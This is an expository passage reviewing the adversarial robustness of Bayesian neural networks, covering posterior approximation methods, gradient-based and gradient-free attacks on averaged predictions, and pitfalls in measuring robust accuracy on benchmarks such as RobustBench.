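# Adversarial robustness of Bayesian neural networks and the regularisation methods proposed to improve it

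## Bayesian neural networks and adversarial examples

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. To classify an input, it averages the predictions of many weight settings drawn from that distribution. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for image classifiers in 2014.

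Researchers disagree about whether the averaging in a BNN gives any protection against adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker (2021) accepted, based on then-recent studies, that Bayesian learning can lead to more robust predictors, but he thought anecdotal evidence was too weak for safety-critical use. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) attacked BNNs trained by several methods and concluded that they have no meaningful inherent robustness. Both sides rely on the same definitions and few training methods.

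### From one set of weights to a distribution

An ordinary classifier passes an input x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A final softmax step converts the outputs into class probabilities that add up to one. Training looks for a single weight vector w with a small loss on the training data D. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

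Bayesian training starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights before the data come in. Most practitioners use a wide Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. This is largely a default: as Wicker notes, how a prior over weights corresponds to a prior over functions is still an open problem. The likelihood p(D | w) is the product of the probabilities that the network with weights w assigns to the training labels. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

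$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

The BNN's prediction is the posterior predictive mean, the class probabilities averaged over the posterior. In practice one draws M weight vectors and averages their outputs:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

A Bayesian neural network averages predicted probabilities, not weights. Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a network that classifies badly.

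The numerator is easy to evaluate for any one w, since it takes a single pass over the training data, but the denominator p(D) is hard to compute because it is an integral over all the weights. For a toy network with 100 weights, a grid with ten values per weight would need 10^100 evaluations of the numerator. A linear model with Gaussian noise has a closed formula for this integral, but a neural network has none because it is nonlinear in its weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) sorts the usual remedies into those that approximate the integrals by sampling and those that use optimisation.

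### Four ways to approximate the posterior

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** samples weights from the posterior using only the numerator of Bayes' rule, p(w) p(D | w), and its gradient. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) explains it with a frictionless puck that slides over a surface of varying height. The height at w is the potential energy U(w) = −log[p(w) p(D | w)], so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each iteration draws the puck's momentum from a Gaussian, then simulates its motion in small "leapfrog" steps. Each of these updates the momentum by half a step, the position by a full step, and the momentum by another half step. Exact motion would conserve the total energy H, which is potential plus kinetic energy. The simulated motion conserves it only roughly, so the algorithm accepts the end point with probability min[1, exp(H_start − H_end)] and otherwise counts the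 old weights again. In one of Neal's example trajectories, the energy rose by 0.41, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.66. The momentum lets the sampler travel far in one iteration, where a random walk would double back.

Researchers treat HMC as the reference standard because its draws approach the exact posterior as the run gets longer, but it is extremely slow. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. A single draw took roughly an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips, and convergence was only partial. About 91% of the predicted test-set probabilities passed the usual check that separate runs agree, but some individual weights clearly failed it. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters,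 so most networks of interest have no HMC posterior to compare with.

**Mean-field variational inference** turns the problem into optimisation. It replaces the posterior with a distribution q(w) that has an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, and then adjusts all the μ_i and σ_i by gradient ascent. The objective is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

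The first term is the expected log-likelihood, which rewards fit to the training labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the prior, the average under q of log[q(w)/p(w)]. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The objective works because of an identity:

$$\log p(D) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big).$$

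The left side does not depend on q, so any increase in the ELBO lowers the divergence from q to the true posterior by the same amount, without computing that posterior. The ELBO's KL term must use the prior because, if it used the posterior, the objective would contain the quantity that the method is meant to avoid.

The KL term is already a regulariser, meaning a penalty in the training objective that favours some solutions over others regardless of how well they fit the data. With a prior of mean zero and standard deviation s for every weight, it works out to

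$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i \left[\log\frac{s}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right].$$

The μ_i² part is ordinary weight decay, which pulls the means towards zero. The remaining parts pull each σ_i towards s. When s = 1, a weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no penalty, one with μ = 2 and σ = 1 has a penalty of 2, and one with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of about 1.8. The objective therefore penalises near-certainty about a weight roughly as much as it penalises a large weight. The penalty does not grow with the dataset but the log-likelihood does, so more data weaken the penalty's influence. Because the formula does not contain the input x, the penalty affects the network's sensitivity to input changes only indirectly, through the weights.

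Training draws fresh noise for each batch of data, sets every weight to its mean plus the noise times its standard deviation, and backpropagates through that sum. The method is also called Bayes by Backprop or parameter-space variational inference (PSVI). *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) defines the resulting network as the optimum over Gaussians with a diagonal covariance matrix. This restriction is severe because a single Gaussian can cover only one of the many separate regions where the posterior is high, and a diagonal covariance matrix leaves out all correlation between weights. Izmailov and colleagues found that this network's predictions were further from those of HMC than were the predictions of a deep ensemble, a set of ordinary networks trained from different random starts.

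**Monte Carlo dropout**, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, is the least demanding of the four. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and practitioners usually disable it for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times with a new random selection of units, and averages the class probabilities. Each selection is one draw of the weights, with the weights of the absent units set to zero. The approximate posterior q is therefore a distribution over versions of one trained weight vector with different units switched off, and the method counts as variational inference with this unusual choice of q. It needs almost no change to an existing network, which explains much of its popularity.

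**Function-space variational inference (FSVI)** moves the KL term from weights to functions. Different weight vectors can compute the same function (swap two hidden units together with their connections, and no output changes), and what a user cares about is the function. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, keep the expected log-likelihood and replace KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) with the divergence between the two distributions over functions that q and the prior induce. This divergence is never larger than the one between the weights. It equals the largest divergence over all finite sets of inputs, which is still impossible to compute, so the method approximates it in two steps:

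1. Near the mean weights m, replace the network with a straight-line approximation, f(x; w) ≈ f(x; m) + J(x)(w − m), where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Gaussian weights then give Gaussian outputs with covariance J S Jᵀ, where S is the covariance of the weights, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians has a closed formula.
2. Replace the search over all sets of inputs with a few random sets of "context points", and take the largest value found among them.

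Rudner and colleagues admit that the second estimate is crude, but it lets the modeller choose where the network should be uncertain. They picked priors with high predictive uncertainty on the context points, so that training pushes the network towards uncertainty there and, given some smoothness, on similar inputs.

FSVI's performance depends heavily on the choice of context points. In a test without adversarial inputs, Rudner and colleagues measured how well the predictive uncertainty of networks trained on CIFAR-10 separates ordinary test images from photographs of house numbers, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Mean-field inference scored 92.1, Monte Carlo dropout 92.4 and an ordinary network 94.7. FSVI scored 98.1 with images from the related CIFAR-100 dataset as context points, but only 94.8 with plain single-colour images. Most of its advantage over an ordinary network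 therefore came from using the CIFAR-100 photographs during training.

### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

Take an ordinary network with fixed weights, an input x and its correct label y. The attacker looks for a perturbation η that makes the loss L as large as possible without exceeding a perturbation size ε:

$$\max_{\|\eta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x + \eta),\, y\big).$$

If x + η is misclassified, it is an adversarial example. The choice of norm ‖η‖ determines which perturbations count as small. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a bound of ε = 8/255 on an image lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(Σ η_i²), and bounding it allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. A value of ε can be interpreted only if the norm is known. For example,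 changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 greyscale image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ norm 0.1 and ℓ2 norm 2.8.

Exact maximisation is computationally intractable in general, so attackers follow the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Suppose an input has two pixels, (0.50, 0.20), the gradient of the loss there is (0.8, −0.3), and ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. FGSM raises the first pixel and lowers the second by 0.1 each, giving (0.60, 0.10). To first order, the loss increases by 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.11. This increase is small, but in an image with thousands of pixels, thousands of such terms add up, and a change too small to see may be enough to change the predicted label.

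FGSM would be optimal if the loss were a straight line within the budget, which it usually isn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

The projection Proj moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value. In the example with α = 0.04, two steps lead to (0.58, 0.12). If the second component of the gradient has changed sign by then, the third step gives (0.62, 0.16), which the projection clips to (0.60, 0.16), a point that FGSM cannot reach. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign with the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than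 ε. On images, both attacks also keep pixel values within their valid range. A PGD attack with 100 steps takes about 100 times as much computation as FGSM.

Both attacks assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients through them. For a BNN, the attacker has access to the approximate posterior and can draw weights from it, and the gradient must account for averaging over those draws. Wicker notes that an attack can prove a network vulnerable at an input but cannot prove it robust there, because a failed search may have stopped at a poor local maximum.

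### Two sources of uncertainty

A BNN offers something that one fixed network cannot, namely a comparison between the draws. The entropy H of a set of class probabilities measures how spread out they are: zero when one class has all the probability, and one bit when two classes have half each. Feng and colleagues split the entropy of the averaged prediction in the standard way:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_q[p(y \mid x, w)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[H(p(y \mid x, w))\big]}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic uncertainty}}.$$

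The first term on the right is the average entropy of the predictions from individual weight draws. The second is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the predicted label from knowing which weights were drawn. A simple example is a posterior with only two members and a problem with two classes.

| Probabilities from member 1 | Probabilities from member 2 | Total entropy (bits) | Expected data uncertainty (bits) | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) |
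|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% / 1% | 1% / 99% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged prediction, 50/50, and the same total entropy, but for different reasons. In the first row, both members are uncertain, as they might be about a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9. In the second, each member is nearly certain but they predict different classes, which suggests that the training data did not determine which class is correct. The third row shows low uncertainty on every measure, and would do so even if both members were wrong.

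### Why one might expect robustness

Averaging the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior may cancel individual errors. An attack on one network exploits the direction in which that network's loss rises fastest. If the draws are vulnerable in different directions, a perturbation that fools one draw will not fool most of the others, and the average prediction is still correct. The gradients also partly cancel. With 100 draws whose gradients are equally long and point in independent directions, the average gradient is typically a tenth as long as each of them. The argument depends on this independence, but all the draws share an architecture and a training set, so they may well share weaknesses.

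The other reason is that disagreement among the draws may reveal strange inputs. Training data constrain the network near the data and leave it freer elsewhere, so the draws should differ more on inputs unlike the training data. If adversarial examples are inputs of that kind, epistemic uncertainty should rise on them, and the system could decline to answer. Feng and colleagues themselves call it plausible that a BNN's predictive uncertainty could identify adversarial examples. But an attacker can optimise the input against the averaged prediction. In a two-class problem, the averaged probability of the correct label can fall close to zero only if nearly all the draws put their weight on the wrong one. A strong enough attack on the average therefore ends in the third row of the table, where the draws agree and epistemic uncertainty is low.

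## Attacking a model that averages over random weights

PGD needs a gradient, but a BNN gives a slightly different one each time because every prediction uses a new random set of weights. The attacker therefore has to choose what to average and how many networks to average over, and poor choices can make a vulnerable model look robust.

### PGD on the averaged prediction

For an input x with correct label y, a white-box attacker proceeds as follows:

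1. Start at x, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Draw M weight vectors from the approximate posterior and run the current input through all M networks.
3. Average the M sets of class probabilities.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss of this average.
5. Differentiate that one number with respect to the input, backpropagating through the averaging step and all M networks.
6. Move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, then project the result back to within ε of x and into the valid pixel range.
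7. Go back to step 2 with new draws, until the steps run out.

The defender then classifies the final input with other draws that the attacker has not seen. Feng and colleagues used 100 draws for this prediction. Their attack used 40 steps with 10 draws each, or 400 forward and backward passes per image, ten times as many as the same attack on an ordinary network.

A gradient-based attack cannot start if every network is so overconfident that its probability for the correct class rounds to exactly 1, because the gradient is then zero. With ordinary networks, attackers often avoid this by using the logits, the scores before the softmax step. But a BNN averages probabilities, so attacking the averaged logits means optimising a different quantity from the one that decides the prediction.

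### Why the attacker should use the loss of the average

Let p_i be the probability that network i gives to the correct class, and let ℓ_i = −log p_i be that network's own loss. There are two natural objectives, which differ only in whether the averaging comes before or after the logarithm:

$$L_{\text{of avg}} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big), \qquad L_{\text{avg of}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \ell_i .$$

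Only the first depends on the BNN's actual prediction. Since ∇p_i = −p_i ∇ℓ_i, the two gradients are

$$\nabla L_{\text{of avg}} = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla \ell_i, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{avg of}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{M}\,\nabla \ell_i .$$

The loss of the average prediction gives most weight to networks that still favour the correct class, while the average of the losses weights all networks equally. If two networks assign the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the loss of the average weights them 0.99 and 0.01, and the average of the losses weights them 0.5 each.

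Averaging the losses gives each ∇ℓ_i equal weight, but ∇ℓ_i tends to be much larger for a network that is already wrong. In a two-class problem, the slope of ℓ_i with respect to the network's log-odds has size 1 − p_i, which is 0.01 for the network at 0.99 and 0.99 for the one at 0.01. The network that is already fooled therefore has 99 times as much influence on an attack that averages the losses. In the loss of the average, the weight p_i offsets this difference, and both networks have the same influence, p_i(1 − p_i) = 0.0099.

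Suppose the attacker can reach either of two new inputs from this starting point:

| Input | p for network 1 | p for network 2 | Averaged probability | Loss of the average | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| A | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.495 | 0.70 | 4.61 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.310 | 1.17 | 2.21 |

Input B damages the prediction far more, but an attacker who maximises the average of the losses would choose A and would even count a move to B as a setback.

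In general, because −log is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the loss of the average prediction is never larger than the average of the losses, as in every row of the table. The average of the losses is therefore a poor objective for an attacker who wants to increase the loss of the average prediction, since raising an upper bound need not raise the quantity below it. It makes sense as part of the training objective, where it enters the ELBO through the first term, the expected log-likelihood, because lowering an upper bound does limit the loss of the average prediction.

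This rule is a case of "expectation over transformation". Athalye and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 to build adversarial objects that fool a classifier under random changes of viewpoint and lighting, and also used it to break defences that rely on randomness. In a BNN, the weights are the random element. Feng and colleagues take the name to mean the loss of the expected prediction, but they note that some works average the gradients instead, which is weaker for convex losses such as the cross-entropy. The two methods are equivalent only if the loss is linear in the prediction, as with the gap between the probabilities of two fixed classes. Because papers use the name for both methods, readers may need to check the formula to know which one an attack uses.

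### How many networks to draw per step

With one weight draw per step (M = 1), there is nothing to average before taking the logarithm, so the attacker's expected gradient is the gradient of the average loss across networks. As M grows, it approaches the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. A hundred steps with one draw each are therefore not equivalent to steps with a hundred draws each, even though the attacker samples many networks either way.

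More draws also reduce the noise. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied the mismatch between the networks that the attacker draws and those that the defender later draws. They consider the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a rival class. If the margin changes linearly with the input, a perturbation must be at least this long to close it:

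$$\text{required length} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\|\text{margin gradient}\|_2 \cdot \cos\alpha},$$

where the gradient is that of the defender's average, and α is the angle between the perturbation and the direction in which the defender's margin falls fastest. With a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of length 0.5, a perfectly aimed attack needs a length of 1.2. At an angle of 60° it needs 2.4, and at 90° or more it never succeeds.

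The angle depends on how noisy the gradients are. Let v be the variance of a single network's gradient, summed over all pixels, divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. If the attacker uses S_A draws and the defender S_I, a rough approximation for inputs with many dimensions is

$$\cos\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + v/S_A)(1 + v/S_I)}} .$$

When v = 10 and the defender averages over 100 draws, the cosine is about 0.29 with one attack draw, 0.67 with ten and 0.91 with a hundred. Most of the increase comes from the first ten draws. A model with noisier gradients needs more draws for an equally strong attack, so using the same small number for every model favours the noisier ones.

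Däubener and Fischer measured the effect on a CIFAR-100 network with a Gaussian distribution over the weights of its last layer. The network had already gone through adversarial training, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 69.15%. At an ℓ∞ perturbation size printed as 8/225 (probably a slip for 8/255), the results were:

| Draws per attack | Robust accuracy | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 0.20 |
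| 5 | 45.0% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.27 |

The number of weight draws the defender uses for a prediction hardly affects robust accuracy. A BNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, had a robust accuracy of 35.8% with one draw and 36.5% with a hundred. More draws bring the defender's gradient closer to the attack direction, which helps the attacker, but they also shrink the gradient, which hinders the attacker by about as much.

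Däubener and Fischer conclude that more attack draws can never fully cancel the benefit of randomness, because the defender's draws remain unpredictable. This is true of the angle, but their derivation suggests that the benefit is small. With unlimited attack draws, the expected fall in the defender's margin per unit of perturbation is the same as if the defender used the exact average. The remaining randomness sometimes prevents a misclassification and sometimes causes one.

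PGD needs fewer draws at each step because it makes new draws every time, so some of the noise cancels across steps. Even with one draw per step, a 100-step attack uses 100 networks. Däubener and Fischer still found that PGD became stronger with more draws per step. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more than ten.

### Attacking a single network at the posterior mean

The approach that needs the least computation avoids sampling weights. In *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) set every weight to its posterior mean, ran FGSM on the resulting ordinary network, and used the perturbed images to attack the full BNN. They tested this on convolutional networks they had trained with mean-field variational inference on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

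On MNIST the attack was about as strong as FGSM with five posterior draws and about 4.2 times faster, taking 88 milliseconds per batch instead of 366. On Fashion-MNIST it was about as strong as FGSM with seven draws. It also beat ten-step PGD with one draw per step, but PGD with more draws was mostly stronger. Running PGD on the mean network made the attack weaker, because the extra steps exploited peculiarities of that network that the sampled networks did not share.

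The method suits work that needs many attacks, such as comparing dozens of model settings, but it overestimates robustness too much for a final measurement. It also works only if the posterior mean is itself a good network, which is more likely for a mean-field Gaussian than for HMC draws from several separate regions.

### Attacks without gradients

If the gradient is uninformative, an attacker can search using only the model's outputs. Interest in this for BNNs grew from a theoretical result in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020): under idealised conditions, including exact inference and unlimited data, the expected gradient of the loss over the posterior is zero. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, adapted three methods:

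- **Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO)** estimates the gradient from small differences. The attacker changes one pixel slightly, records how the loss of the BNN changes, does the same for the other pixels, and passes the estimate to FGSM or PGD. A full estimate for a 28 × 28 image takes 784 queries beyond the first, and each query averages many networks.
- **A surrogate** is an ordinary network that imitates the BNN. The attacker replaces each training label with the BNN's predicted probabilities, trains the surrogate on them, attacks it with gradients, and hopes that the result also fools the BNN.
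- **A genetic algorithm** starts with a set of random perturbations within ε and scores each by the loss it causes. It compares random pairs, keeps the better of each, combines the winners, changes some of the offspring at random, and repeats. It uses no gradient, not even an approximate one.

Yuan and colleagues used ℓ∞ perturbation sizes of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. The genetic algorithm helped most against networks sampled with HMC. On MNIST, PGD left these networks with a robust accuracy of about 95%, and the genetic algorithm fooled them on up to 40% of the images that had survived PGD. On Fashion-MNIST the improvement was up to 30%. The surrogate also beat PGD on the HMC networks for MNIST, while ZOO did about as well as PGD. For the other inference methods on Fashion-MNIST, PGD was the strongest attack.

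Yuan and colleagues took the HMC results as a sign that gradients can mislead someone attacking a BNN. But their PGD attack used only five steps and averaged the gradients of the individual networks, which is weaker than using the gradient of the loss of the average. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of genetic search's advantage came from the weak baseline. Feng and colleagues later broke all their BNNs, including those sampled with HMC, using 40 steps of PGD on the loss of the average, though at larger perturbation sizes.

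A failed ZOO attack can also be weak evidence of robustness. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that ZOO was substantially less effective on BNNs than on ordinary networks, and presents this as a check that does not depend on gradients. However, ZOO estimates the gradient of the same loss that gradient-based attacks use, by comparing its values at nearby points. If rounding makes the loss flat around the input, those differences are zero too. A genetic algorithm can compare points that are further apart, so it may still find a slope.

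AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a common standard for ordinary networks. Its setting for randomised models runs two versions of PGD with adaptive step sizes and averages gradients over 20 random passes at each step. If each pass draws one set of weights, this averages the gradients of separate losses, which has the drawback described above. The user can avoid this by wrapping the BNN so that every pass averages the probabilities over many draws and returns their logarithm. The softmax inside the attack's loss then recovers the averaged probabilities. Feng and colleagues recommend AutoAttack when PGD fails. They also suggest attacking a few fixed posterior draws as an ordinary network, to check whether the apparent robustness comes only from the sampling.

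### Attacks on regression and on the whole predictive distribution

In regression there is no class boundary to cross, so the attacker has to specify what a successful attack would be. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, define two goals. The first is to move a point prediction μ(x′), such as the predictive mean or an expected profit, towards a chosen value G\*. The attacker minimises ‖μ(x′) − G\*‖², whose gradient is

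$$2\,(\mu(x') - G^*)^{\top}\,\nabla\mu(x').$$

Both factors are averages over the posterior. If the attacker estimated both from the same draws, their errors would be correlated and the product would be biased, so Arce and colleagues use separate draws for each.

The attack is simplest in Bayesian linear regression. The predictive mean is xᵀm, where m is the posterior mean of the coefficients, so a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can shift the prediction by at most ε‖m‖₂. Averaging gives no extra protection in this case. With a common Gaussian prior, m is the solution of ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients.

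Arce and colleagues tried to drive the predictive mean to twice the average response on three real datasets. The root-mean-square distance that remained between the prediction and this target was:

| Dataset | No attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| California house prices | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |

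These perturbation sizes are ℓ2 lengths in each dataset's own features, so they are not comparable with one another or with those for images.

The second goal is to change the whole predictive distribution, including its spread. The attacker chooses a target distribution π_A(y) and minimises the KL divergence from it to the model's prediction. The gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,[\nabla p(y\mid x', w)]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,[p(y\mid x', w)]}\right],$$

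where both inner averages are over the posterior. The loss of the average has the same ratio in its gradient. If the target puts all its probability on one wrong class, the attacker is minimising minus the logarithm of the averaged probability of that class, which is a targeted version of the classification attack.

A ratio of two sample averages is biased for any finite number of draws. Arce and colleagues remove the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo. They pick a sample size at random from a doubling sequence, with larger sizes less likely. They compute the ratio from the full sample, subtract the average of the ratios from its two halves, and divide by the probability of having picked that size. Over many repetitions, the average of these corrections approaches the ratio for an infinite sample. If each size is 2^1.5 times less likely than the one before, the average sample size is only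 about 2.2 times the smallest.

The predictive variance is often harder to change than the mean. In linear regression with known noise, it is the sum of the noise variance, which the attacker cannot affect, and a term from uncertainty about the coefficients. With plenty of training data, the second term is tiny near the data, so attacking the variance achieves little. In simulations, Arce and colleagues found that the attack achieved more when the training set had only ten points, or when the inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, which leaves the model uncertain in some directions even after 1,000 observations.

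Arce and colleagues used the wine data again to attack a BNN with three hidden neurons, drawing posterior samples with a self-tuning version of HMC. In one attack, a winery misreports a wine's chemical measurements to a rating agency to increase its profit. Its expected profit under true reporting was about 1.4, and a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.5 was enough to raise it to the target of 3. In another attack, the target was twice the predicted mean quality and four times the variance. At ε = 0.7, the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9. They also applied these methods to the entropy of image classifiers, which matters for systems that reject uncertain inputs.

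### Attackers who do not have the model

Apart from the three gradient-free methods, which need only the model's outputs, all of these attacks assume white-box access. An attacker who cannot even query the model can build a similar one, attack that, and rely on the perturbation to transfer. Arce and colleagues tested this on the wine network, again with a target profit of 3 and ε = 0.5. An attacker who had the training data but not the architecture did almost as well as one with full access. The other attackers ended further from the target:

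| What the attacker has | Remaining distance from the target |
|---|---|
| The 7 most predictive of the 11 features | 0.43 |
| One third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 least predictive features | 1.36 |

Attacks transferred less reliably in the simulated linear regression, where the attacker had a different prior and different training data from the same source. Small attacks on the mean worked about as well as with full access, but attacks on the variance failed at every perturbation size. This is plausible because the variance depends on where the defender's training points lie, while the mean depends mostly on a trend that both datasets share.

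The wine network is far smaller than any image classifier, so these figures are weak evidence of how well attacks transfer to larger BNNs. Feng and colleagues list transfer attacks by someone without access to the posterior as an open question. They consider the question more pressing now that practitioners build priors from public pretrained networks, which an attacker can also download.

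## Measuring robust accuracy, and the errors that inflate it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A better attack can only lower it, so every published figure is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be wrong, and blamed much of this on the difficulty of testing.

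### What the figure depends on

A robustness figure means little without the settings of the attack that produced it. For a BNN, the main ones are:

| Setting | Effect on the measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Norm and ε | They determine how far the attacker may move the input |
| Number of steps | Too few steps end the search while the loss is still rising |
| Step size | Tiny steps cannot reach the edge of the allowed region, and huge ones overshoot |
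| Restarts | Each new random starting point is another chance to escape a poor local maximum |
| Weight draws per step | With few draws, the gradient is noisy and partly follows the wrong objective |
| Weight draws per prediction | With few draws, the defender's answer varies from run to run |

An attack can be weak even if it runs for many steps. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, often below the value a better search reaches. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack fools no additional images.

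An evaluator who runs several attacks should count an image as correct only if it survives all of them. Suppose that one attack fools images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools images 41 to 90. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they give 10%. A BNN needs more care because its predictions are random. If the evaluator tries 20 restarts and counts any misclassification as a success, some successes will be due to chance in the model's random draws. For randomised models, Croce and Hein therefore choose the attack that does best on each image on average over five runs.

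### Customary perturbation sizes and a yardstick

Feng and colleagues used the ℓ∞ perturbation sizes most common in the literature: 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At these sizes, an attacker can fool an undefended network on nearly every image. A good defence can withstand such attacks, at least on MNIST, where Croce and Hein measured robust accuracies above 90% at 0.3 for five published networks.

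The usual benchmark for CIFAR-10 is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from published defences. For all but one, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of them.

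In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has just altered, and added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists their network first. The network with which Madry and colleagues popularised adversarial training in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. An ordinary network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack.

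Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The MeanSparse network reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its unusual extra operation lowered this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the higher figure as the best result. Another network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers transferred perturbations from the model it was based on. Some papers also don't run the full suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, and its accuracies were about half a point above those on the leaderboard.

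A robustness figure should be reported with the accuracy on unaltered images, since defences usually lower that accuracy. Bunzel compared 41 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 list with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the defended ones were 7.9 points less accurate on average.

None of the titles on RobustBench's list mentions a Bayesian network, so it is an outside standard for BNNs. It also accepts only models that meet certain restrictions, on the grounds that a standard attack cannot give accurate results for every kind of model. Computation is another obstacle to applying the standard to BNNs. For an image that is never misclassified during the attack, the two PGD versions alone take 1,000 steps. With ten weight draws per step, that is 10,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 400 for the PGD attack that Feng and colleagues used.

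### Why the gain from a defence depends on ε

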